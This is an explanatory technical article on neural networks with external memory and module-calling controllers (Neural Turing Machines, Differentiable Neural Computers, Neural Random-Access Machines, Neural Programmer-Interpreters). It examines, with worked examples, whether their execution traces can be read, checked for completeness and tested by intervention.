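# Neural networks with explicit memory and controllers: how they execute algorithms and whether they are easier to audit

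## What a neural controller with external memory is, and what auditing it would require

A neural network with external memory works on data held in a separate set of addressable cells, much as a processor works on data in a computer's main memory. At each step, a part of the system called the controller selects which cells to use and which operation to apply. In some designs the operations themselves, such as comparing two numbers or adding one to a counter, sit in separate modules with fixed inputs and outputs. The best-known early example of a network with external memory is the design in *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014). Networks of this kind copy sequences, sort lists, search graphs and do arithmetic. Because their working data sits in cells with addresses, an outsider seems able to follow the computation step by step, which is very hard with an ordinary network.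 Whether they can depends on what else happens inside the network, and most of the evidence comes from small algorithmic tasks.

### A program and a network for the same job

A program can find the smallest number in the list 7, 3, 9, 2 by keeping two values, an index i that counts the items read so far and a running minimum m. After the first item, i = 1 and m = 7. Then m drops to 3, stays at 3 when the program reads 9, and ends at 2. The pair (i, m) is the program's algorithmic state, meaning the values it needs to take its next step. The sequence of these pairs is its execution trace, which a person can check by hand.

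A stronger check is to prove that the program is correct without running it. The proof uses a loop invariant, which is a statement that is true after every pass through the loop. Here, the invariant is that m equals the smallest of the first i items. This holds after one item. If it holds after i items, then keeping the smaller of m and the next item makes it hold after i + 1. So the program is correct for any non-empty list.

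A recurrent neural network also reads a list one number at a time, but it carries a vector h from step to step. In a simple version, the update is h′ = ReLU(Wh + ux), where x is the number just read, W and u are weights that stay the same from run to run, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The entries of h are hidden activations, which are intermediate values that the network computes afresh on each run. They have no labels, and the design doesn't reserve one entry for the index or another for the minimum.

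The weights come from gradient descent. Training starts from random weights, runs the network on examples and computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers are. The training program then computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the cycle many thousands of times. When the loss depends only on the answers, it does not penalize weights that produce good answers by an untidy method.

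A close relative of the minimum-finding task shows how untidy it can get. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks. One of them finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. It has 432 weights and a state of 16 numbers. Two of its 16 neurons, with values a and b, together track the running maximum. For each input x, they update approximately as a′ = ReLU(a + b) and b′ = ReLU(x − a − b). On the inputs 3, 1, 5, the pair (a, b) becomes (0, 3), (3, 0), (3, 2), so the sum a + b is 3, 3, 5. A programmer would keep the maximum in one variable, but this network splits it between two, with the previous maximum in a and any increase from the latest input in b.

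ARC's researchers also decoded three neurons that compare the latest number with maxima taken over parts of the list. Most of the other eleven neurons have dense connections, and the analysis stalled on those. ARC sets a high bar for full understanding, requiring an explanation to account for the network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights. The largest network the group believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters.

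### Processor, main memory, instructions

Graves and colleagues compare the controller to a computer's processor, the external memory to its RAM, and the hidden activations of a recurrent controller to the processor's registers, which hold a few values internally. The comparison can be extended to modules, which act as the instructions. A minimum search on such a machine could keep the list in cells 1 to 4, the running minimum in cell 5 and the index in cell 6. At each step the controller would fetch the next item, send it and the value in cell 5 to a comparison module, write the result back to cell 5 and call an increment module on cell 6. A log of the addresses and calls would then look much like a trace of the program.

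A recurrent controller is harder to audit because it can carry information forward in its activations, which act as registers, without writing it to memory. Graves and colleagues observed that a feedforward controller, which keeps no activations between steps, often makes the network's operation more transparent, because reads and writes are easier to interpret than a recurrent network's internal state. However, a feedforward controller can combine only as many stored vectors per step as it has read heads, the components that fetch from memory.

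Gradient descent cannot improve a network's choice of a single memory cell, because a jump from one cell to another has no slope. Attention avoids this problem by using a weighted lookup, called soft addressing. Each cell i receives a weight w(i) between 0 and 1, the weights add up to 1, and the value read is the weighted sum r = Σ w(i)M(i), where M(i) is the content of cell i. If the cells hold 7, 3, 9 and 2 and the weights are 0.05, 0.9, 0.05 and 0, the lookup returns 3.5, a number that no cell contains. Hard addressing picks exactly one cell, so picking the second cell here would return 3. Transformers, the networks behind current large language models, use the same kind of weighted lookup, with positions in the text in place of cells.

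Another common design, the graph neural network, spreads the data over the nodes of a graph, with a vector at each node. At each step, every node sends a message to each of its neighbours, which a learned function computes from the two nodes' vectors and the edge between them. Each node then combines the messages it receives, often by taking the largest value in each position, and another learned function uses the result to update the node's vector. Shortest-path search fits this pattern well because a message can carry the sender's distance from the start plus the length of the edge, and the receiver can keep the smallest total.

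*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) uses this format for 30 textbook algorithms. For sorting, each list item is a node, and the network predicts a pointer from each item to the one before it. Because all the nodes can exchange messages at once, the network may need only one step for a search that a program does in a loop, and the benchmark uses shortened traces for this reason. Even a correct trace therefore need not match the textbook algorithm line for line.

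The loop invariant ensures that the minimum program works on inputs of any length, but a neural network has to learn length generalisation, which is correct behaviour on inputs longer than any in training. Veličković and colleagues trained networks on inputs of 16 items and tested them on 64. Their message-passing networks scored above 90% on nearly all tasks at the training size and averaged about 45% at the larger one. These were early baselines, but the gap suggests that the networks had not learned the textbook procedures, which work at both sizes.

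More data of the same kind may not close the gap. According to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), model size and the number of training examples are in many cases not the critical factors. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) finds that the length of the training examples determines which behaviours can be observed, while how reliably a network learns them depends on the number of examples.

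### Why right answers do not settle the matter

Auditing, in the sense that matters for these machines, means checking from the inside which steps a system takes. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access, where an auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs, from white-box access to weights, activations and gradients. Black-box access is enough to measure accuracy. Sorting shows why it cannot establish the steps. Here are two methods at work on the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1:

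| After pass | Insertion sort | Bubble sort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 5, 4, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1, 5 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 | 2, 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Insertion sort inserts each new item in its place among those already sorted, while bubble sort swaps neighbouring items so that the largest remaining one moves to the end. Veličković and colleagues point out that every correct sorting method gives the same output for the same input, so only the intermediate states can distinguish them.

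Auditing requires faithful interpretations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An interpretation can easily be one without the other. Among the assumptions they found in earlier work is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which the sorting table contradicts. They also warn that claims that a method is "inherently interpretable" need to be verified. Attention, for example, was considered inherently interpretable until later experiments cast doubt on it. The warning also applies to the addresses in a soft memory, because they are attention weights.

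Comparing the mistakes two systems make can sometimes show that they use different methods when their scores don't. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared which images people and image-recognition networks got wrong. The errors overlapped little more than they would by chance, which suggests very different strategies. But this comparison can't distinguish between two systems that both sort without errors.

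Trained networks can represent their inputs in the same way but compute the answer differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two small transformers to add numbers modulo 59, where the count starts again from 0 after 58. Both networks arranged the 59 numbers around circles. The one with ordinary attention then added the two angles, as one does with a clock face. The other, whose attention was constant, took the midpoint between the two points and computed which slice of the disc it fell in. In the midpoint method, the score for the correct answer contains a factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, where a and b are the inputs and w is the angle between successive numbers. This factor shrinks when the two points lie nearly opposite each other, since their midpoint is then close to the centre. Angle addition has no such factor. An auditor who found only the circles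 would have described both networks identically.

Sometimes a network does not keep the state that a textbook algorithm would. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, with average accuracy of 99.92%. Each network gives a number about 3.4 times the attention weight of a number one smaller, and copies the number with the most weight. It does not scan the list, so an auditor would not find an index or a running maximum.

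### Four questions for an audit

An audit of the steps has to establish whether the state is readable, complete and causal, and whether the reading is guaranteed for every input or holds only for the inputs tested.

A state is readable if an auditor can translate the network's numbers into the values an algorithm would use. Integers in labelled cells need almost no translation. The running maximum in ARC's network was also readable, but only after someone discovered that two neurons had to be added to get it.

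The readable state is complete if nothing else, apart from new input, affects later steps. In the minimum program, for example, the lists 7, 3 and 3, 8 both lead to i = 2 and m = 3, and the program then behaves identically in both cases whenever the same numbers follow. If two runs of a network show the same readable state, receive the same further input and still diverge, information is reaching later steps through a side channel, a route outside the readable state. Controller activations are obvious candidates, as are the decimals of a stored value that an auditor has rounded to a whole number.

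Testing whether the state is causal requires intervention, because a value can be present and correct without anything depending on it. The standard experiment, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) defines plainly, copies a value from one run into another. For example, when the minimum program runs on 4, 1, 6, 8, m = 1 after two items. In a second run, on 7, 3, 9, 5, we stop after two items, replace m = 3 with 1, and let the program continue. It returns 1, which is not in the second list. If a memory cell in a network plays the role of m, copying its value between the same two runs should also make the network return 1.

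*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) measures faithfulness as the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) gives the exact version of the idea, which requires a map from network states to algorithm states. The map must cover every state of the algorithm, and under it, interventions on the network must have the same effects as interventions on the algorithm.

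Passing this test is necessary, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that it is not sufficient. They imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can be read but affects nothing. Yet an analyst who searches the activations for a direction to swap can settle on one halfway between this neuron and the direction that makes verbs singular or plural. Swaps along it change the verb according to gender, which wrongly suggests that the model uses gender to choose the verb. Sutter and colleagues then found such false features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Memory with fixed cells should make this mistake less likely, since the auditor can swap a whole cell without searching for a direction, though the vector inside the cell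 may still need decoding. Trained networks also contain visible structure that they barely use. Zhong and colleagues found extra circles in their midpoint network that played no significant part in its final predictions.

Gross and colleagues could test every input because there are only about 16.8 million lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each. Testing them all took roughly 2^47 arithmetic operations. By reasoning from the mechanism they had found, they reduced this to about 2^25 and could still prove an accuracy of at least 95.3% on average. Proofs that used less computation gave weaker bounds, around 70% or less. These results cover accuracy only on lists of exactly four numbers.

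Weights set by hand can do better. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) constructs a transformer that marks the largest number in a list of any length. Attention delivers the maximum to every position, and a small network then checks whether it equals the number already there. The argument does not depend on the length of the list, and the loop invariant works for the same reason. But the argument assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, and physical machines have other limits too. The copying network of Graves and colleagues had 128 memory cells, and on longer sequences its writes wrapped round and overwrote its earliest entries.

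## Reading and writing an external memory

The memory of a Neural Turing Machine (NTM) is a table of N cells, each holding a vector of W numbers. The controller accesses it through read heads and write heads. Each head's position is a soft address, meaning a weighting w over the cells. An auditor can log a head's position as a single address, as with an ordinary computer, only when nearly all the weight lies on one cell.

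### One step of the Neural Turing Machine

*Implementing Neural Turing Machines* (Collier and Beel, 2018) describes the memory operations in eight equations. At each step, the controller gives every head a key k, a key strength β, a gate g, a set of shift weights s and a sharpening exponent γ. The head uses these to compute its new weighting in four stages.

The calculation starts with a content lookup, which compares the key with every cell by cosine similarity, K(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|). This is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A second formula converts the similarities into weights:

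c(i) = exp(βK(k, M(i))) / Σⱼ exp(βK(k, M(j)))

Suppose four cells hold (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0), and the key is (1, 0). The similarities are 1, 0, 0.6 and −1. With β = 10, cell 1 receives 0.982 of the weight and cell 3 0.018. With β = 1, cell 1 receives only 0.46.

The gate then mixes this lookup with the head's weighting from the previous step, w⁻:

v(i) = g·c(i) + (1 − g)·w⁻(i)

If g = 1, the head starts from the lookup result alone, and if g = 0, it ignores the contents of the cells and starts from its previous position.

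Next comes the shift. The shift weights s say how much of the weighting moves by each allowed distance, such as one cell back, no cells or one cell forward, and the last cell connects round to the first:

x(i) = Σⱼ v(j)·s(i − j)

In the example, with g = 1 and all the shift weight on one cell forward, the weighting becomes (0, 0.982, 0, 0.018). Sharpening then raises each weight to the power γ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

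w(i) = x(i)^γ / Σⱼ x(j)^γ

With γ = 2, cell 2 gets 0.9997 of the weight, so the head reads (−0.0003, 0.9997), almost exactly the content of cell 2. In one step, the machine has located the cell that matches the key and read the one after it. The associative recall task requires this operation. The network receives a list of items, then one of them again, and must output the item that followed it.

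Writing erases first and then adds. The controller supplies an erase vector e, with entries between 0 and 1, and an add vector a. For each position in the cell's vector, the new content is:

M′(i) = M(i)(1 − w(i)e) + w(i)a

If w(i) and e are both 1, a replaces the old content completely. Otherwise some of the old content remains. In the minimum search from earlier, cell 5 holds the running minimum 7 and cell 6 holds the index 1. The next item is 3, so the machine should replace the 7. If the write head puts 0.9 of its weight on cell 5 and 0.1 on cell 6, with e = 1 and a = 3, cell 5 then holds 0.7 + 2.7 = 3.4. The index in cell 6 also changes from 1 to 1.2, although the write was meant only for cell 5.

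### How an address blurs

Without sharpening, small errors in the shift accumulate. Suppose a head should stay on one cell, but its shift weights are 0.1 for a move back, 0.8 for no move and 0.1 for a move forward. Treated as probabilities, these weights have a variance of 0.2, and the variances of successive shifts add up. If g = 0 and γ = 1, the variance after 20 steps is 4 (a standard deviation of 2 cells), and only about 20% of the weight is still on the original cell. With γ = 2, each sharpening undoes most of the spread, and about 96% of the weight stays on the cell no matter how many steps follow.

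The machine's complete state includes the previous weightings as well as the cells, because the gate reuses those weightings. Two runs with identical cells can diverge if their heads were in different places. In Collier and Beel's version, the controller also receives the vectors that the heads read at the previous step. An auditor therefore has to record the cells, the weightings and the last vectors read, even with a feedforward controller.

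### What the Differentiable Neural Computer adds

Two years later, Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016) introduced a successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC), in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*. They list three drawbacks of the NTM: it has no mechanism to stop blocks of stored data from overlapping, it cannot free a cell for reuse, and when a write head jumps to another part of memory, the order of the writes before and after the jump is lost. The DNC keeps the content lookup but replaces the shift with extra records about the cells.

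One record is a usage number u(i) between 0 and 1 for each cell. Writing to a cell raises its usage. After a read, the controller can open a free gate, which lowers the usage of the cells that the head has just read. With w as the last write weighting and ψ(i) as the share of cell i that the free gates leave in use, the update is:

u′(i) = (u(i) + w(i) − u(i)w(i))·ψ(i)

The DNC finds space for new data by sorting the cells from least to most used. Each cell's allocation weight is one minus its usage, multiplied by the usages of all the cells ahead of it. Three cells with usages 0.2, 0.5 and 1 receive weights 0.8, 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and 0. The controller can write to a newly allocated cell, to one found by content lookup or to a mixture of the two, or it can switch writing off.

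A table of temporal links records the order of writing. The entry L(i, j) is close to 1 if the DNC wrote to cell i immediately after cell j. Multiplying a weighting by L moves the head forwards to the cell written next, and multiplying by the transpose of L moves it backwards. Each read head then combines the backward weighting b, the content lookup c and the forward weighting f:

w = π₁b + π₂c + π₃f

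The three numbers π, called the read mode, add up to 1. An auditor can use them to see how a head found its cell, since the weighting shows only which cell it found.

Graves and colleagues tested memory reuse by giving a differentiable neural computer ten sequences to copy in turn, 50 vectors in all, with only ten memory cells. The records of gate activity were easy to follow. The free gate was active while the network read a sequence back, and the allocation gate was active while it wrote the next one into the same cells.

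### What researchers read from the heads

Wayne and Graves wrote in their plain-language account of the DNC, *Differentiable neural computers* (2016), that they could analyse how the network used its memory by visualising which locations it read to produce each answer. Researchers had already done this with the NTM. As *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* puts it, "we can watch where they read and write".

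For the copy task, Graves and colleagues trained an NTM on sequences of 1 to 20 random vectors of eight bits each. The weightings were sharply focused and moved along the memory one cell at a time. From this they inferred a procedure:

- Start at some cell. Write each input vector to the current cell and move on by one.
- At the end marker, return to the starting cell.
- Read the current cell, output its content, move on by one and repeat.

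This reading shows that the addresses are readable. It doesn't test whether the state is complete, and it involves no intervention on the cells. The NTM made far fewer errors than an LSTM (long short-term memory, a common recurrent network) on sequences of up to 120 vectors, which gives some evidence about other inputs. But a program following the procedure exactly would make no errors until its memory was full. The pseudocode therefore describes what the network usually does, and auditors cannot treat it as a proof about every input.

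In the priority sort, the NTM received 20 binary vectors, each with a priority between −1 and 1, and had to output the 16 with the highest priorities in order. The head records suggested that the priority determined approximately where the network wrote each vector, and that it then read the cells in sequence. *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* says NTMs "kind of cheat" at sorting. The method needs no comparisons between items, unlike insertion sort and bubble sort. As with copying, the head records make the method readable, but only an experiment that changed a priority or a write address would show that one controls the other. The method may fail when, for example, many items have nearly equal priorities and are written to the same few cells.

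Graves and colleagues gave the DNC each graph as a list of triples in random order, such as (Oxford Circus, Tottenham Court Road, Central line), with each name encoded as a three-digit number. They trained DNCs on random graphs and tested them, without retraining, on a map of the central London Underground with 84 connections and a family tree with 54. The DNC followed random seven-step routes on the Underground with 98.8% accuracy and worked out four-step family relations, such as a maternal great-uncle, with 81.8% accuracy. It found a shortest path in only 55.3% of the four-step cases. The best LSTM they found reached only 37% on the first and easiest lesson in following routes, after almost two million examples.

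To decode the memory cells, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the matching input triple from each of 40,000 vectors that the DNC had written. Before following a route, the network stored each connection in a separate cell. One read head then followed the temporal links forwards through the instructions, while the other used content lookup to find each station. In one run, the last lookup key decoded as a triple with Oxford Circus as the start, the eastbound Central line as the connection and no destination. The cell it retrieved held the full triple, with Tottenham Court Road as the destination.

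Addresses, read modes and contents are all readable here, although the published diagrams look cleaner than the raw decoding because Graves and colleagues left out labels that did not occur in the example. They also changed the size of the memory after training and found that the number of cells a DNC needed rose with the number of triples in the graph, so the network depends on having a cell for each connection. They do not report testing a single cell, for example by replacing Tottenham Court Road with another station and checking whether the route changed.

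The shortest-path task shows why visualisations should be interpreted cautiously. Graves and colleagues thought that the network explored outwards from both the start and the destination until the two searches met. A correct search of this kind always finds a shortest path, but the DNC found one in little more than half the cases on the Underground. At best, the description fits part of what the network did.

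A block puzzle given to the DNC raises the harder question of whether a decoded value is a decision. The puzzle had a three-by-three board and up to six numbered blocks. The DNC received up to ten goals, each labelled with a letter and made up of constraints such as "block 6 below block 2", and was then told which goal to carry out. It learned by reinforcement learning, receiving rewards for satisfying constraints instead of examples of correct moves. In 20 training runs of each design, only DNCs completed the full sequence of lessons.

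For 800 games, Graves and colleagues identified the memory cells that the DNC read when it was told which goal to pursue. They then looked at what each cell held when the DNC last wrote to it, up to about 60 steps before the first move. A classifier predicted the first move from these contents with 89% accuracy, compared with 17% using only the moves' frequencies. The researchers concluded that the DNC had written a plan to memory before acting.

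The result shows that information about the move can be decoded early. But the best first move depends on the goal and the starting board, which the network had already received, so a classifier might work out the move from this stored information even if the network had not yet selected it. To distinguish the two cases, an experimenter would have to change the decoded move while leaving the stored goal intact, and check whether the network's behaviour changed to match.

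### Hard addresses

Hard addressing avoids this blur by selecting a single memory cell. *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Continuous and Discrete Addressing Schemes* (Gulcehre, Chandar and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine that can use soft or hard addressing. Each cell has a learned address vector, which stays fixed after training, and a content vector, which the controller reads and writes. The controller compares its key with both vectors, so it can find a cell by its address as well as its content.

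With hard addressing, the machine draws one cell at random during training, using the weights as probabilities, and after training it always takes the cell with the most weight. Ordinary gradient descent cannot train such a choice, so Gulcehre and colleagues used REINFORCE, which makes a choice more likely if the result was better than expected and less likely if it was worse.

They tested the design on bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of synthetic questions about short stories. One story says that John is in the playground and picks up a football, and then asks where the football is. These are the mean error rates:

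| Controller | Addressing | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Soft in training and testing | 12.8% |
| Feedforward | Soft in training, hard in testing | 57.2% |
| Feedforward | Gradual change from soft to hard in training, hard in testing | 37.8% |
| Feedforward | Hard in training and testing | 68.3% |
| Recurrent | Soft in training and testing | 29.5% |
| Recurrent | Hard in training and testing | 27.9% |

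An auditor who logs only the most heavily weighted cell treats a soft head as a hard one. When Gulcehre and colleagues made trained soft networks use only that cell, the error rate rose from 12.8% to 57.2%. The smaller weights evidently affected the results, so a log of the top addresses would have been an incomplete record of those networks. This test is stronger evidence than a picture of the heads because it changed the addressing directly.

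With the recurrent controller, hard addressing worked better than soft addressing. The gain grew when each head could access the memory three times per step, with errors of 21.8% for hard addressing and 24.2% for soft. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that some questions require precise retrieval of one stored fact. Even with hard addressing, the memory may not hold everything the network uses, because a recurrent controller can bypass it. They added a training penalty to stop the network from working as a simple recurrent network without using its memory. In separate tests on the NTM's tasks, the soft version learned both copying and associative recall, but the hard version learned only copying.

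### Repairs to the DNC

In *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness*, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019) examined the DNC's internal activity and found three faults, each of which also affects what an auditor can conclude from the memory.

The content lookup compares the key with the whole cell, including the part the network needs to retrieve. Suppose a network marks the start of a sequence by putting 1 in the first position of a cell, and the data in the rest of the cell form a vector of length 3. A key that specifies only the marker has a cosine similarity of 1/√(1 + 9) ≈ 0.32 with this cell. In a memory of 16 cells where the other 15 have similarity 0, a key strength of 3 gives the marked cell only about 15% of the weight. A higher key strength would increase this weight, but the similarity would still depend on data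 that should be irrelevant to the lookup.

Csordás and Schmidhuber let the controller produce a mask, which multiplies both the key and the cell before the comparison. With a perfect mask, the similarity in the example is 1 and the marked cell receives about 57% of the weight. The mask also shows which part of the cell the network is searching by. In a task where the network had to retrieve either half of a stored item from the other half, the mask changed with the type of question.

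The DNC's second fault is that it frees a memory cell without erasing it. Lowering the cell's usage marks it as available, but content lookup can still find the old contents. A network that marks the start of each new sequence may therefore retrieve the start of an old one. An auditor who skipped the cells marked as free would miss data that still affected later steps, so the record would fail the completeness test. The fix multiplies the contents by ψ, the same factor that lowers the usage, so a ψ near 0 erases them.

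The temporal links also blur. Each imprecise write adds noise to the link table, and each step along the links multiplies by that table again, so the spread grows exponentially. Csordás and Schmidhuber added a sharpening step like the NTM's and tested it on a copying task with many repeats. Without sharpening, the network barely used its forward links and relied on content lookup, probably with a learned counter as the key. With sharpening, it followed the links in every block. An observer can tell these two methods apart from the read modes, without decoding any memory cells.

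The original DNC failed this copying task when there were many repeats, while the version with all three repairs solved it. On bAbI, masking and proper erasure without sharper links worked best, reducing the mean error from 16.9% to 9.5%.

### What the cells contain

An auditor who can see which memory cell a network is using must still decode the cell's contents. The DNC stores learned vectors, so Graves and colleagues could read its triples only by training a classifier with known answers. Csordás and Schmidhuber suspected that the original DNC solved short copying tasks by using a different key for each repeat, but they could not easily confirm this because the keys and the written vectors are both hard to interpret.

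Newer networks use similar addressing and have the same problem. According to the review *Memory-Augmented Transformers* (2025), current transformers with added memory refine the content lookup of the NTM and DNC for much larger memories, and many use learned gates to control what they write. Analysts still read these memories by following the addresses and by training decoders.

*ELMUR* (2025) applies both methods to a transformer with memory in every layer, on a task that requires it to remember a colour. Across 1,000 runs, the network typically made one dominant write to a dedicated slot just after seeing the colour, then left that slot unchanged. After that write, a decoder could read the colour accurately from the first layer's memory, and less accurately from deeper layers. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) traces retrieved slots back to the words that the network stored in them.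 When the network recalled a six-digit number hidden in a long text, most of the slots it retrieved held the correct next digit. Both analyses show that the memory's contents can be read, but neither alone shows that changing a slot would change the answer.

*The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) shows that a network can store much of the information it needs without learning to retrieve it. Its networks store pairs of keys and values in a single matrix instead of separate cells. In seven networks that had failed to learn the task, a decoder could still partly recover the values from memory. An auditor who looked only at the memory might have wrongly concluded that these networks were using the stored values.

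In networks that had learned the task, the same study replaced each network's query with the exact key under which the network had stored the pair. Accuracy fell from 93–97% to 19–40%, even though the exact key should have made retrieval easier. The networks depended on queries of a particular learned form, so the key that worked for the decoder did not work for them. A successful decoder can therefore show that information is present and still give a poor account of how the network retrieves it.

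### Training that does not always succeed

All of these readings come from networks that researchers managed to train, which was often difficult. In three of the seven open-source versions of the NTM that Collier and Beel examined, gradients reportedly sometimes became invalid numbers, which made training fail. Training also depended heavily on the memory's starting contents. When every cell began at 0.000001, the network learned to copy about 3.5 times faster than when it also had to learn the starting values. With random starting values, it did not learn to copy in the time allowed. Using the small constant, Collier and Beel trained the network stably on three of the five original NTM tasks.

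The DNC's error also varied widely between training runs, even with the same design and training data. On bAbI, the best of 20 networks had a mean error of 3.8%, but the average over all 20 was 16.7%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points. An analysis of the heads describes one trained network, so an auditor would have to repeat it after retraining.

Even successful training may not produce the intended algorithm. Leon (2026), in *Modular Neural Computer*, reports that a DNC learned to find the minimum of a short array but did not do so robustly on substantially longer ones. The report is brief and gives no array lengths or error rates, so it is weak evidence about where such networks fail. Still, the search needs to store only an index and a running minimum, however long the array is, and a DNC has ample room for both. Leon responded by designing a machine whose weights implement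 the algorithm directly, without training. An auditor of a trained DNC could not tell from a clean record of its heads on short arrays whether the same steps continue on long ones.

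## Controllers that call separate modules

The controller of a Neural Turing Machine has to learn every operation it performs, even adding one to a counter. Designs with separate modules supply these operations, so the controller only chooses which modules to use and what to send them. A log of the module calls is more informative when a programmer wrote the modules, such as an addition routine, than when they were trained, because a trained network labeled "find" may do something else.

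### Wiring modules into a circuit

*Neural Random-Access Machines* (Kurach, Andrychowicz and Sutskever, 2015) describes a controller that calls 14 ready-made modules. READ and WRITE access the memory, and the others supply constants, do simple arithmetic, compare two numbers or pick the larger or smaller. A few registers hold working values. Registers and memory cells store whole numbers from 0 to M − 1, where M is the number of cells, so any stored number can also serve as an address.

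During training, each register or cell actually holds a probability distribution over these numbers, so that gradient descent can train the machine. A module m with two inputs handles distributions by this rule:

P(m(A, B) = c) = Σ P(A = a)·P(B = b), over all pairs with m(a, b) = c

If a register holds 2 with probability 0.9 and 3 with probability 0.1, the increment module returns 3 with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1. When a module takes two inputs, the rule treats them as independent, even if both come from the same register. Adding this register to itself therefore gives 5 with probability 0.18, although doubling 2 or 3 never gives 5. An auditor therefore cannot treat the distributions as a list of possible runs of an ordinary program.

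One step of the machine goes like this:

- The controller receives a single number from each register, the probability that the register holds 0.
- It outputs the wiring for the modules, which run in a fixed order. Each module input is a weighted mix of the registers and the outputs of earlier modules.
- It outputs a second set of weights, which mix the registers and module outputs into the new register values.
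- It outputs a probability of stopping.

Kurach and colleagues call the wiring a "fuzzy circuit". To draw it as an ordinary circuit, one keeps only the connection with the largest weight at each input, and every register then holds a single number. In one small example, cells 1 to 5 hold 2, 10, 6, 8 and 9, and the machine has to copy them to the cells from 6 onwards. The published register values at the fourth step fit this circuit:

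```
r4 (2) ----------> READ --> 10 --+
                                 +--> WRITE 10 to cell 7
r4 (2), r2 (5) --> ADD ---> 7 ---+

r3 (1) --> INC --> 2 --+
                       +--> MIN --> 2 --> new r4
r2 (5) ----------------+

r4 (2) ---------------------------------> new r3
r2 (5) ---------------------------------> new r2
```

The machine reads cell 2, adds the offset 5 to find the destination, and writes 10 there. The same circuit runs at every step from the second onwards. It copies each number twice because the pointer in r4 advances only on every other step. The repetition is unnecessary, but the method is easy to follow. The diagram also shows that the circuit depends on the layout of the memory. MIN stops the pointer at the last item only because the offset equals the length of the array, which is true when the copy starts directly after the original.

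After this simplification, the only input to a feedforward controller is whether each register holds 0. With four registers, it can produce at most 2⁴ = 16 circuits, and an auditor can list them all. Kurach and colleagues analysed the circuits for copying an array and for incrementing its items, and verified by hand that both work on arrays of any length, given enough steps. In these two cases the registers and the memory are the complete state, and an auditor can see from the wiring exactly what each new value depends on.

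The diagram is accurate only if the simplified machine behaves like the original. It did on six of the ten tasks. On the other four, which involved linked lists, merging sorted arrays and walking down a tree, the original networks had error rates of at most 1% at the training sizes, but the simplified versions had error rates of at least 70%. These tasks evidently depended on the weaker connections, so a diagram without them describes a machine that doesn't work. Training on the hard tasks was also unreliable. Even with the best settings, usually only about 11% of runs reached zero error.

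Another way to avoid fuzzy circuits is to use discrete values from the start. In *Towards Modular Algorithm Induction*, Abolafia, Singh and colleagues (2020) built a controller that works on a tape of ordinary symbols. At each step, it picks a module, two cells to read and one cell to write. Users supply the modules, and the controller has no hidden memory, although its input includes its previous module choice and head positions. It learned copying, reversing and multi-digit addition, among other tasks, and worked on much longer inputs than those in training. However, learning when to stop made training unstable, so they used an oracle that ends the run when the tape matches the correct answer, in both training and evaluation. A log of a successful run therefore shows how the controller reached the answer, but not whether it could have recognised the answer without the oracle.

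### Calling named subprograms

In ordinary software, programs call smaller programs. Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, trained a controller to work this way. The Neural Programmer-Interpreter (NPI) stores each program as a learned vector. At every step its controller, an LSTM, receives the current program's vector and arguments, along with a view of the environment, such as the digits under four pointers on a scratch pad. It outputs a key that selects the next program, three whole numbers as its arguments, and the probability that the current program has finished.

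When one program calls another, the machine puts the caller's hidden state on a stack and starts the new program with a blank hidden state. It restores the caller's state when the new program ends.

To add 96 and 125, the program ADD first calls ADD1 on the rightmost column. Since 6 + 5 = 11, ADD1 writes a 1 in the output row and calls CARRY, which moves the carry pointer left, writes a 1 and moves the pointer back. ADD then calls LSHIFT, which moves all four pointers one column to the left, and repeats the process there. Written as an indented list, these calls look like the trace of a handwritten program. Only the lowest-level program, ACT, changes the scratch pad. The environment executes each pointer move and write exactly, but the trained controller determines when to call ACT, ADD1 or CARRY.

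This log is readable because Reed and de Freitas trained the network to produce it. They supplied complete execution traces, which specified at every step the next program, its arguments and whether to stop. Each trace gave the network far more information than the right answer alone, and it needed few of them. With eight traces it sorted arrays of 20 numbers almost perfectly, whereas a sequence-to-sequence LSTM needed more than 250 examples to sort well. After training on sums of up to 20 digits, it also added numbers of up to 3,000 digits without error.

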